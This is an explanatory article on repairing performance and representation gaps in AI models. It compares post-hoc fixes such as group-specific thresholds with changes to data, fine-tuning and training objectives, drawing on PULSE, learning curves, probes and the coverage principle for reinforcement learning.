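# Repairing Coverage Gaps in AI Models: Fine-Tuning and Filtering or New Training Data and Objectives

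## Coverage gaps and the stages at which they can be repaired

AI models often work less well for some groups of people, languages or kinds of case than for others, and sometimes they misrepresent a group or leave it out. Developers can try to repair these gaps late, by adjusting a finished model or what it shows users, or early, by changing the training data or objective. Early repairs usually cost far more, but late ones do not always work.

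PULSE (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), a program that turns a blurry photo of a face into a sharp one, is a well-known example. The lost detail can't be recovered, because many sharp faces shrink down to the same blurry picture, so PULSE searches for a face that fits. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator that other researchers had already trained on photos from Flickr and that turns lists of random numbers into realistic faces. PULSE starts from a random list. It generates a face, shrinks it, compares the result with the blurry input and adjusts the numbers to bring the two closer, then repeats these steps a hundred times. In June 2020 a Twitter user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama and got back a white man (Andrey Kurenkov, The Gradient, 2020).

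One could try to repair this at several stages. A warning beside the picture changes only what the user reads. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) offers a method that leaves the generator unchanged, but in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021), Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues write that they do not know how to apply such methods to reconstructing a given photo. They replaced the search procedure instead. One could also fine-tune the generator, training it a little further on a smaller, chosen set of faces, or collect a balanced set of photos and train a new generator from scratch.

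A coverage gap is a group, language or kind of case that a model serves markedly worse, or portrays less accurately, than others. In some gaps, the model makes more mistakes. For example, commercial programs that guess gender from a photo failed far more often on darker-skinned women. In others, the output misrepresents the group or leaves it out. Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, and face-sharpening programs lose the bindis and headscarves in the original photos.

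A test for one form can miss the other. After the Obama picture, Menon and colleagues measured how often PULSE found any face that matched the input when shrunk. It succeeded for 79.2% of photos of Black people, 83.4% of photos of White people and 90.2% of photos of Latino or Hispanic people. Those differences are modest, but the test didn't measure whether the face resembled the person in the original photo. Conversely, Jalal and colleagues point out that a program could pass all of their tests of representation by rebuilding every minority face as a member of the right group, even if the image quality were miserable.

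### How a model is made, and where each repair acts

Developers first collect data, such as web pages or photographs. They then usually apply a training-data filter, a rule or classifier that removes unwanted documents or images before training. These steps determine who appears in the data, how often, and alongside what other content. At this stage, developers can repair a gap by adding material about the neglected group, training on that material more often, or loosening a filter that was removing it.

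Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model starts with random weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and training adjusts them to minimise or maximise a quantity called the objective. For a language model, the objective is usually success at predicting words in a text. The objective includes the label the model has to predict, and a badly chosen label can create a gap by itself. For example, an American health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Changing the objective generally means training the model again.

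Pretraining produces a base model, which fine-tuning then adapts to a particular task. For example, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on over 400,000 online biographies to predict a person's occupation. For chatbots, all the training after pretraining that teaches a language model to follow instructions and preferences is usually called post-training. Repairs at this stage change the weights, but they start from the weights that pretraining produced.

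Once the system is in use, developers can still apply an output patch, which changes what the system shows or decides without changing its weights. For example, they can block a label, rewrite a prompt or set a new threshold. They can also add a guardrail, a separate model that blocks certain inputs or outputs. Some unfairness arises only during use. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what ‘algorithmic bias’ is (… and what it is not)* (2021) cites judges in Kentucky who more often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to grant bail when the defendant was Black, a disparity that retraining the tool would not have fixed.

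Continued pretraining falls between adjusting a finished model and training a new one. The developer takes a base model and continues training it with the pretraining objective on newly chosen data, such as a large body of Swahili text. As in fine-tuning, training starts from the existing weights, so it takes much less compute than a full run, and the model keeps both the knowledge and the habits it acquired in the original run. But because the model learns from raw text in bulk, it can pick up vocabulary and facts that a few thousand worked examples could not cover. Closing a gap this way therefore does not show that a lighter repair would have been enough or that the developer had to start again.

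In practice, people often choose the stage of repair ad hoc. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) warns that repairs chosen this way may improve a chosen fairness score with little practical effect, and at worst widen the disparity they were meant to reduce. Whether a repair has had either result depends a good deal on what one measures.

### Measuring a gap

Overall accuracy can hide a coverage gap. Jalal and colleagues tested PULSE on images of 500 dogs and 125 cats, using a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats. From inputs of eight by eight pixels, PULSE turned 10 of the dogs into cats and 101 of the cats into dogs. The error rate per group was therefore 2% for dogs and 81% for cats. Overall accuracy was still 82%, while worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group for which the model does worst, was 19%.

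They replace the search with posterior sampling, which draws an image at random from those that could have produced the blurry input, favouring likelier images. On the same test, it made 59 errors on dogs and 70 on cats. Overall accuracy fell to 79%, while worst-group accuracy rose to 44%. Because there were four times as many dogs, a cat was still almost five times as likely as a dog to be reconstructed as the wrong animal. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to equalise the number of errors, which always gives a minority the higher error rate.

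Yes-or-no decisions need separate measures for missed cases and false alarms, because the two errors can hurt different people. The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that the model finds. Steed and colleagues used it for the biographies, where their classifier recognised surgeons described as "he" about 1.3 times as often as surgeons described as "she". The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that the model flags. It matters more for a classifier of abusive comments, because false positives can silence people who merely mention that they are gay.

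Suppose such a classifier screens 500 comments that mention gay people and 500 that do not, with 100 abusive comments in each set. It flags 90 of the 100 abusive comments in each set, a true-positive rate of 90%. But it also flags 80 of the 400 harmless comments that mention gay people, a false-positive rate of 20%, and only 20 of the 400 that do not, a rate of 5%. Equalised odds requires both the true-positive and false-positive rates to match across groups, so this classifier fails it.

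It could pass by flagging 80 harmless comments in each set. That would be levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Worst-group accuracy would stay at 82% (410 of 500 comments). A gap measure on its own is therefore weak evidence of a repair.

### Is it the data?

The Obama picture set off an argument about the causes of bias that still shapes how people choose repairs. On 21 June 2020 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said PULSE made everyone look white because its network had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." Her objection extended beyond algorithms,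 and in a tutorial that VentureBeat quoted, she said that fairness is "about society as well".

LeCun listed five causes of bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective and how people deploy the model. He did so the day after the remarks for which people often remember him as blaming data alone, a reading he rejected. According to the tweets collected in The Gradient, he still held that data matters most, because modern networks learn their own features from raw input, which leaves "data as the primary source of bias". He thought the data was clearly to blame in the case of PULSE, and that the most efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category appears during training. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, fairly replied that equalising categories is itself an algorithmic choice, so the two sides did not always draw the line between data and algorithm in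 the same place.

Menon and colleagues' own checks gave LeCun some support. Neither changing the region of StyleGAN's latent space that PULSE searches nor restarting the search from many random points seemed to have an effect. An outside analysis had also found that 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generates were White, so the fault seemed to be in the generator rather than in the search.

Jalal and colleagues thought this understated the role of the search. If four in five animals are dogs, and a cat is at most twice as likely as a dog to produce any given blur, then the probability that a blur shows a dog is never below 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds. A program built to maximise accuracy will therefore always pick the dog, so its decision rule turns a 20% share of cats in the data into none in the output.

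In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) ran a test similar to LeCun's thought experiment. They trained each of five face-sharpening methods twice, once on a set in which over 80% of the faces were White and once on a racially balanced set, and counted how often each method reconstructed a face as a different race.

| Method | Wrong race, mostly White training set | Wrong race, balanced training set |
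|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| pSp (computes the generator's numbers directly, without a search) | 56% | 37% |
| fair-pSp (pSp with added fairness terms in training) | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM (a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step) | 68% | 36% |

Training on balanced data nearly halved DDRM's errors but barely changed those of PULSE, the system LeCun had been talking about. Posterior sampling did better when trained on the skewed set than PULSE did when trained on the balanced one. The researchers also tried inputs so blurred that they carried no information about race. PULSE turned nearly all of these into White faces when it had been trained on mostly White faces. After training on balanced data, it produced no White faces and almost exclusively ones that a classifier labelled Southeast Asian or Latino. New data therefore changed which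 groups PULSE favoured, much as LeCun predicted, but PULSE still favoured some groups over others. Part of the gain in the table may come from size rather than balance, because the balanced set was also about four times as large (some 87,000 photos against 20,000).

A year after the Twitter exchange, Sara Hooker, then at Google Brain, made the general case in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (Hooker, 2021). She accepts that gaps often begin with groups that are scarce in the data, but argues that design choices determine how much the scarcity hurts those groups, so harm is "a product of both the data and our model design choices". One of her examples is differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can leak about any single person by capping each example's influence and adding noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate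 Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that it lowers accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. Compressing a model to reduce the computation it needs has a similar effect, and so can stopping training early, since networks learn rare features late.

Hooker also makes the practical argument that resampling or reweighting the data requires knowing in advance which attribute is causing the problem and having reliable labels for it and its proxies. This is rarely possible for huge collections of images or text. She does not, however, tell anyone to ignore the data.

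A third position holds that the small dataset added last matters most. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that image classifiers inherit gaps from pretraining, but that modest changes to the fine-tuning set can correct much of the resulting bias. In one test, a classifier had to detect bags under the eyes. When women made up only 20% of the fine-tuning photos with eye bags, the false-positive rates for men and women differed by 46 percentage points. Raising the women's share to 30% cut the difference to 27 points with no loss of performance, and raising it to 40% cut it to 5 points with a slight loss.

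Wang and Russakovsky also fine-tuned models on 128 photos to recognise household objects from around the world. Raising the share of geographically diverse photos from 10% to 20%, about 13 more pictures, increased accuracy from 8.4% to 21.7%. A model with more diverse pretraining, fine-tuned on the original mix, reached only 13.1%. These scores are all low, given that an answer counted as correct if the right object was among the model's top five guesses. They tested only one, fairly small type of network, and they did not test stereotyped portrayal, which they expect to carry over differently.

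The evidence for rebalancing fine-tuning data is less encouraging in language models. Steed and colleagues found that the fine-tuning data explained far more of the final gap than the bias they could measure in the base model, and that reducing the base model's bias beforehand did little. Yet when they balanced "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation, the pretrained model's gaps hardly changed. Deleting every comment that mentioned an identity term from the abuse classifier's fine-tuning data did not remove its bias either, unless they also skipped pretraining. Their classifier marked the word "gay" as toxic even when it appeared alone, and they suspect that RoBERTa had already learned from the web how people use such words.

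## Finding the cause of a gap before choosing a repair

The argument over PULSE was about the causes of bias in general. A developer can test for the cause in a particular model, which usually costs far less than a new training run. The developer can count the group's examples in the training data, plot the model's error on the group against the number of examples, train a simple classifier on the model's frozen features, and audit the labels. If the model writes answers, the developer can also sample many of them and check whether any are good.

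Before that, it helps to check that the groups' scores are comparable. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes a model that predicts persistent opioid use after surgery. The model scored substantially better for Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, than for White patients. The difference shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics. The raw scores partly reflected which patients were in each group, so they were not a reliable measure of how well the model worked for either group.

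### Counting the group

The easiest test compares a group's share of the training data with its share of the people the model will serve. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) call the share of the training data the group's allocation and acknowledge that it is an imperfect proxy for representation. A low allocation is a reason to suspect that too little data caused the gap, but it doesn't show that it did.

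Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. The predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, even though White patients made up 70.8%. Differences in death rates did not explain the pattern either, because Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but the predictions for them had very different error rates.

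In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned classifiers of chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments on eleven versions of each dataset, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. The X-ray classifier did equally well on old patients whether or not it had trained on any. The skin classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had never trained on images from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the earlier training data nor poor initial performance reliably predicted whether the group would benefit from a larger share. Because the total was fixed, if performance on a group didn't change with its share, other people's images were as useful for that group as its own, but more images overall might still have helped.

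In some kinds of model, a group's share of the training data does predict performance well. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* reports a nearly linear relation between a group's share of the training scans and the detector's performance on that group, with correlations of 0.98 for sex and 0.97 for age, but only 0.68 for race. An anomaly detector learns what ordinary scans look like and flags those that differ. It could therefore flag healthy people from a group that was rare in its training data, which may be why the group's share matters so much.

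### Bias, variance and noise

To explain why counts mislead, Chen, Johansson and Sontag split each group's error into three parts. For any one person, the main prediction is the majority vote of many models of the same type, each trained on a fresh sample of the same size. The optimal prediction is the best guess anyone could make about that person from the recorded information.

- Noise is the error of the optimal prediction itself. It arises because people with identical records can have different outcomes.
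- Bias is the error that comes from the main prediction differing from the optimal one, typically because the type of model is too rigid. This is the statistical sense of the word and has nothing to do with prejudice.
- Variance is the error that comes from individual models departing from the majority vote, because each saw a different sample.

A group's average error is the sum of its noise, bias and variance. (For yes-or-no predictions, some signs in the sum change, because a model that disagrees with a wrong majority of models is right.) The gap between two groups is therefore the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. Suppose a model errs on 10% of one group, with 6 points from noise, 2 from bias and 2 from variance, and on 20% of another, with 6 from noise, 3 from bias and 11 from variance. Variance accounts for nine of the ten points between them.

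Each part has its own remedy. If the groups differ in variance, more examples of the worse-served group will reduce it. If they differ in bias, the developer needs a more flexible model, as when a straight line fits one group's pattern but not the other's curved one. If they differ in noise, the developer needs new information about each person, such as another medical test. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that when two groups differ in noise, no model can equalise their errors without either new information or extra bias or variance. In that case, a developer who equalises error rates without collecting new information does so by making the model less accurate for the better-served group.

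Their study of income found a gap with more than one cause. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. It missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men. Raising the number of training examples from 1,000 to 10,000 cut that difference by 40%, so variance accounted for much of it. But the fitted curves implied that unlimited data would leave a difference of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and 8 in false alarms.

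They then looked for the groups where the gap was widest. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, compared with 54% of women and 46% of men in all other occupations. One possible reason is that the census variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, finer job categories would help more than more records with the same columns.

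Variance is the easiest of the three parts to measure, because a developer can retrain on resampled data and see how much the predictions change. Noise and bias are hard to estimate when each record has many variables. But noise does not depend on the model, so it cancels out when a developer compares two models on the same data. If a more flexible model narrows the gap and its variance is no lower, the simpler model's bias was part of the cause.

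### Plotting error against the number of examples

A learning curve shows how much of a group's error more data would remove. The developer trains the model on random subsets of increasing size, measures each group's error on held-out data, and fits a curve to the results. Chen, Johansson and Sontag averaged over 50 repetitions and held out at least 20% of the data each time. The curve usually has a constant part that more data can't reduce and a part that shrinks as a power of n, the number of examples. Hutter (2021) notes in *Learning Curve Theory* that in simple models with a fixed number of parameters, error typically falls in proportion to 1/√n or 1/n.

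Take an invented group whose error is 0.08 + 0.9/√n, and beside it another with the same curve but a floor of 0.20.

| Examples of the group | Error with a floor of 0.08 | Error with a floor of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.125 | 0.245 |
| 1,600 | 0.103 | 0.223 |
| 10,000 | 0.089 | 0.209 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.081 | 0.201 |

With 400 examples, 0.9/√n is 0.045, and with 10,000 it is 0.009. Collecting 9,600 more examples therefore lowers the first group's error from 0.125 to 0.089, which is most of the improvement that more data could bring. The other group also gains 3.6 points but ends with more than twice the first group's error. More of the same data cannot lower its error below 0.20, so the developer would have to look for bias, noise or bad labels. Returns also diminish, because halving the removable part of the error takes four times as many examples.

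Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, used such a curve on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They measured AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It was 0.986 overall but 0.81 for patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. They retrained with more patients of this kind, some from other hospitals, and held the rest of the data fixed. The subgroup's AUROC rose, and performance on all patients improved slightly. More data was therefore a sensible repair but an incomplete one, because even with 2,000 such patients in training, the subgroup's AUROC would have been comparable to that of many of the other weak subgroups they had found.

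Data from a new source may not have the same effect as more data from the original source. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), also a study of intensive care, started with 1,000 records and added a subgroup's records from other sources. For nearly all combinations of subgroup and test hospital, larger additions did not reliably bring larger gains. A curve fitted to one hospital's records is therefore weak evidence of how adding another hospital's records would affect performance.

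The floor is also the hardest part of the curve to estimate, because at practical sample sizes the shrinking part dominates. Alloula and colleagues found that their power-law fits changed a lot with small changes in the data, and used straight lines instead. Rolf and colleagues add a further term for the total number of examples from all groups, since a model can learn about one group from another:

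error for group g ≈ σ²/(n_g)^p + τ²/n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the total, and δ is the floor. The constants σ and p set how much the group's own data matters and how fast its effect fades, and τ and q do the same for the pooled data. The X-ray result for old patients fits a group with a very small σ. To separate the two effects, a developer has to vary the number of examples from the group and the total independently.

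Repeated training runs would be too expensive for large language models, but one run can produce several curves. During pretraining, *Adaptive Data Optimization* (2024) fits a separate curve, with its own floor, to the training loss of each data domain. In principle, a developer could treat a language as a domain and check whether its loss was still falling when training stopped.

### Testing the frozen features

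A high floor doesn't show what the model has failed to learn. In an image classifier, the layers before the last turn a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer weighs those numbers to reach a decision. The network may never have learned the features that matter for a group. Or it may have learned them but given more weight to a spurious correlation, which is a pattern, such as the background of a photo, that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about.

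Developers can use a probe to tell these cases apart. As *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) explains, the developer replaces the last layer with a new one and trains it on a fresh set of labelled images, keeping the rest of the network frozen. Each group must appear equally often in this set, so that the spurious correlation no longer holds. If worst-group accuracy on separate test images is now high, the frozen layers already contained the necessary information.

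*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) shows that a model's original output can be a misleading guide to what the model has learned. The researchers trained classifiers to tell water birds from land birds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. When the training set had no birds on the "wrong" background, worst-group accuracy was only 38.4%. But on pictures with the background removed, classifiers trained on the full pictures did about as well as those trained on birds alone. The classifiers trained on full pictures had learned what the birds looked like but still relied on the background when it was present.

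*BiasFlow* (2026) reports a similar test on photos of faces. Worst-group accuracy was 40% with a last layer trained on biased data and 83% with one trained on balanced data. The two layers were also trained with different algorithms, so the data may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who sees a jump that large would do well to try retraining only the last layer before collecting a new training set.

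A low result is harder to interpret. The network may lack the features and need further training or different data, but a probe trained on a few dozen balanced examples can also score low because of its own variance. *Freeze then Train* (2022) reduced this problem by drawing ten balanced subsets and averaging the resulting weights. It also probed the network before it was trained on the task. When the true feature did not reliably predict the label, ordinary training improved the network's features less, and on the bird pictures it could make them worse than before. A developer who finds that training has made the features worse may do better to return to the earlier weights than to add data.

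The frozen features also help predict whether a group needs its own examples. Alloula and colleagues found that a group's share of the data mattered more when the pretrained network represented that group and the others differently. If the network represents the X-rays of old and young patients similarly, what it learns from one group carries over to the other. They proved a version of this for when only the last layer changes, but the evidence for whole networks is a correlation and some preliminary experiments.

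The group in which a gap appears may not be the right one to repair. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a chest X-ray task in which accuracy differed between groups because a spurious correlation was more common in some than in others. For example, a tube might be visible in most of the diseased men's X-rays but in few of the diseased women's. Sorting patients by sex would reveal a gap, but the useful division would be between X-rays with and without a tube. The researchers argue that repairs based on the wrong grouping can make matters worse.

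### Auditing the labels

The earlier tests all depend on the labels being correct. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, the model can learn to miss it too, and test data with the same mistakes will hide the failure. To audit the labels, experts relabel a random sample from each group without seeing the original labels, then compare error rates across groups.

Mislabelling does more harm to a group that the model can easily tell apart from others. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers marked a random 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy, trained ten models on these labels and ten on the correct ones, and tested all of them on correct labels. Where a classifier could not easily tell from the images which group a patient belonged to (an AUROC below 0.9), the wrong labels did no statistically significant harm, because the models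 learned the right rule from the other group. As the groups became easier to tell apart, the mislabelled group's results got worse. A label audit is therefore most urgent for groups that the model can easily distinguish.

Labels can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing, as when health-care costs are used to measure illness. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* calls this target misspecification. More examples with the same label would only train the model to predict the wrong target more accurately.

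### Sampling many answers

A language model that usually answers badly about some group may still sometimes give a good answer. This matters for the choice of repair because reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, has the model write answers and then makes the rewarded ones more likely. It can't reinforce good answers if the model never writes any.

If the chance of a good answer to a given prompt is p, the chance of at least one good answer in N independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.2 and N = 16, this is about 97%. With p = 0.001, it is 1.6% for 16 tries, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 tries.

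By the same formula, a failed test proves little. If 16 samples contain no good answer, p could still be as high as 17%, since at that rate all 16 would fail about one time in twenty. Concluding with the same confidence that p is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row. The calculation also has to be done separately for each prompt. If a model always answers a fifth of the prompts correctly and never answers the rest, its average p is 0.2, but 16 tries will still solve only a fifth of the prompts, not the 97% that the formula gives for that average.

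*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a fuller version of the test, to be run before any post-training. It includes checking the reasoning behind a random sample of the correct answers, because a model can guess correctly when there are few possible answers. When good answers are too rare to find, Qu breaks the task into component skills and tests each separately. For example, a model might fail at arithmetic problems written in Swahili. If it can understand the sentences and do the sums but can't combine the two, worked examples of the whole task may be enough. If it can't understand the sentences, it probably needs more Swahili text first.

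Qu's experiments with three small language models suggest that reinforcement learning can fail to improve a model that reliably performs every step of a task if the model never produces a complete solution during training. When the models first learned from a modest number of worked examples of the combined task, reinforcement learning brought substantial gains.

### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a theory of why this test matters. Response coverage is, roughly, the probability that a model gives to good answers before post-training, and it is not the same thing as the coverage of groups in the data. Their exact definition compares the model with a source of good answers, such as the training data or an ideal model for the task. For a chosen number N, they measure

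Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

where x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the good source, π(y|x) is the probability the source gives that answer, and π̂(y|x) is the probability the model gives it. Cov_N is thus the share of good answers that the model makes at least N times too rare, and a low value is better. If the source gives an answer half the time and the model gives it once in a thousand, the ratio is 500. The answer counts as missed at N = 100 but not at N = 1,000.

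They link this measure to best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N answers and a scoring rule picks the best. Good coverage is sufficient for this method to work. If Cov_M is at most one half, 2M × ln(1/ε) samples are enough to bring the average reward to within Cov_M + ε of the good source's. With M = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is about 600 samples.

Good coverage is also necessary for best-of-N to work on every task. If a model has poor coverage, best-of-N fails on a task that rewards only the answers the model gives at least 2N times less often than the source does. Each try has at most 1/(2N) of the source's chance of success, so N tries together have at most half of it. The average reward therefore falls short of the source's by at least half of Cov_2N. This task is a worst case, and the model may still do well on others.

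Pretraining usually minimises average loss, which can hide poor coverage because it is an average over all the data. For example, 90% of prompts might need answer A and 10% answer B, with the model unable to tell which is which. If it gives each answer half the time, its average loss is 0.69. If it gives A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, the loss falls to 0.47, but on the prompts that need B, the chance of at least one right answer in four tries drops from 94% to 4%.

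Chen, Huang and colleagues observed the same effect in a small transformer trained to find paths through graphs. In the training data, 90% of the graphs followed one rule and 10% followed the opposite rule. Average loss kept improving throughout training, but coverage was best partway through, when the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well. Coverage then worsened as the model improved on the common kind at the expense of the rarer one. A developer who chose the version with the lowest loss would have had a worse starting point for post-training.

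Real language models show a similar conflict. Cov_N can't usually be computed for them because nobody knows the source's exact probabilities, so researchers use pass@K, the share of prompts that the model solves at least once in K tries. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model while skipping the examples on which it had already improved most. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this lowered its single-try accuracy on 378 programming problems from 53.0% to 51.4% but raised its pass@16 from 74.7% to 78.8%. Across their experiments, starting reinforcement learning from the higher-coverage versions raised final single-try accuracy by up to 4 points.

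In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the initial probability matters. They rewarded several models for producing one particular film quotation, with no credit for coming close.

| Model | Chance of the quotation before training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
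| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model failed completely because it never produced the quotation and so never earned a reward. Partial credit helped models that started with a small chance of success. When Qwen3-1.7B earned more for text closer to the quotation, its success rate rose to nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, another model's success rate rose from 4% to 10% with an all-or-nothing reward, and to 92% with credit for intermediate steps. A poor sampling result is therefore stronger evidence against using an all-or-nothing reward than against post-training as a whole. But Clay and colleagues could design such precise partial credit because they already knew the full solution, which few developers repairing a coverage gap will know.

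The theory has limits. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N selection to work, but say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are still unclear. One reason, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), is that best-of-N always samples from the original model, whereas reinforcement learning samples from a model that keeps changing and may lose coverage during training. The main theorem on why pretraining produces good coverage assumes that the type of model being trained can match the data's distribution exactly. The theory also assumes that prompts come from the same distribution in pretraining and post-training, and applying it to a particular task requires assuming that good answers are reasonably common in the data.

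None of these experiments concerned demographic groups, so applying the principle to such groups is an inference. It seems reasonable, but the assumption about the data is especially doubtful for a neglected group, since the web may contain few accurate answers about it. Scoring a portrayal of a group is also harder than checking a sum, because no simple program can distinguish a fair portrayal from a stereotyped one. Cov_N averages over all prompts, so a model could miss every good answer about a group that features in 2% of them and still have a Cov_N of only 0.02. A developer should therefore sample answers to prompts about that group and have people who know the group well judge them.

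## Changing a model's outputs without retraining it

Repairs that change a model's outputs without retraining it, such as new thresholds, blocked labels and rewritten prompts, require the fewest resources. They add nothing to what the model has learned, so their success depends on what the model can already do.

### A separate threshold for each group

Many models give each person a score, and the system approves everyone above a threshold. If one group's scores run low or predict poorly, a single threshold produces more errors for that group. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed keeping the score and choosing a different threshold for each group.

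The developer starts with a sample of records containing each person's score, group and true outcome. For each group, they calculate the true-positive and false-positive rates at every possible threshold. These pairs of rates form the group's ROC curve when plotted. The developer then picks thresholds that make both rates match across groups and, among those, the ones with the lowest total loss from errors. Equal opportunity, a looser standard than equalised odds, requires only the true-positive rates to match.

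Suppose a lender scores 200 applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group would repay a loan.

| Applicants | High score | Medium score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Group A, would default | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Group B, would repay | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Group B, would default | 10 | 40 | 50 |

If the lender approves only applicants with high scores, it lends to 90% of the repayers in group A but only 50% of those in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to medium raises that 50% to 90%, which satisfies equal opportunity. But the lender then approves 50 of group B's 100 defaulters instead of 10, and a default can hurt the borrower as well as the lender.

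Equalised odds is harder to reach. Unless the lender approves everyone or no one, no pair of thresholds gives both groups the same approval rate for repayers and the same rate for defaulters. The lender would have to use a lottery. For example, it could take a random half of group A and approve one in ten of them by chance, then approve only high scores among everyone else. It would then lend to 50% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in each group. This is levelling down, because group B gains nothing from it. More generally, equalised odds limits every group to what the score can achieve for the group it predicts worst.

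None of these changes affects how well the model ranks people within a group. In the example, the chance that a random repayer outranks a random defaulter (the AUROC, counting ties as half) is 0.92 in group A and 0.78 in group B, whatever the thresholds. Forty of group B's repayers and forty of its defaulters have the same medium score, so no threshold can separate them. Separating them would take a better model or more information about each applicant.

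Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups than for White people. Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely than White or Asian people to qualify under a single threshold. The researchers calculated the profit of a lender that makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single threshold kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8% and equalised odds 80.2%.

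They regard this cost as an incentive, because it falls on the lender, who can reduce it by predicting better for the worst-served group. Even so, they advise using separate thresholds only when better features and more data are no longer an option. The method, like the tests for a gap's cause, needs records with correct outcomes.

Matching rates also have limits as a test of fairness. Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary cases with identical statistics for scores, groups and outcomes. In one, the score relied on group membership itself, while in the other it relied only on something like wealth, which differed between the groups and directly affected repayment. Many people would judge these cases differently, but no test that uses only scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish them.

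### Knowing each person's group

A system that applies separate thresholds needs data on each person's group when it makes the decision. Many organisations don't record race, and some may not be allowed to use it. American law generally prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Legal scholars disagree about whether using such a trait to reduce a disparity counts as disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 is more explicit about employment tests, forbidding employers from using different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

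Removing group membership from the data is not a safe alternative. Hardt and colleagues point out that other features often reveal it, so a model can reproduce the same gap without receiving it as an input. A developer who is not allowed to use group membership in decisions may still be able to use it in testing, and can then look for a single model that ranks people in every group more accurately.

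### Thresholds against more elaborate methods

By 2023 researchers had published hundreds of papers that aimed to improve on this method. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested five of the resulting techniques, two that alter the data before training and three that alter the training itself. They combined these with four standard types of model and also included the standard models on their own, for a total of 20 methods. They trained each method with 50 random settings, producing 1,000 models per dataset. Their main datasets came from an American census survey and covered five prediction tasks, such as income and health insurance, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. In all, they trained 11,000 models in 11 test scenarios.

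Earlier comparisons were often unfair to thresholds. The competing methods started from different models, and some left a small gap between groups while thresholds had to remove it completely. Cruz and Hardt dealt with the first problem by what they call unprocessing. For every model, including those trained for fairness, they chose the group thresholds that made it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This showed how good each model's underlying scores were. They then took the most accurate model and reset its thresholds for each size of gap they were willing to allow.

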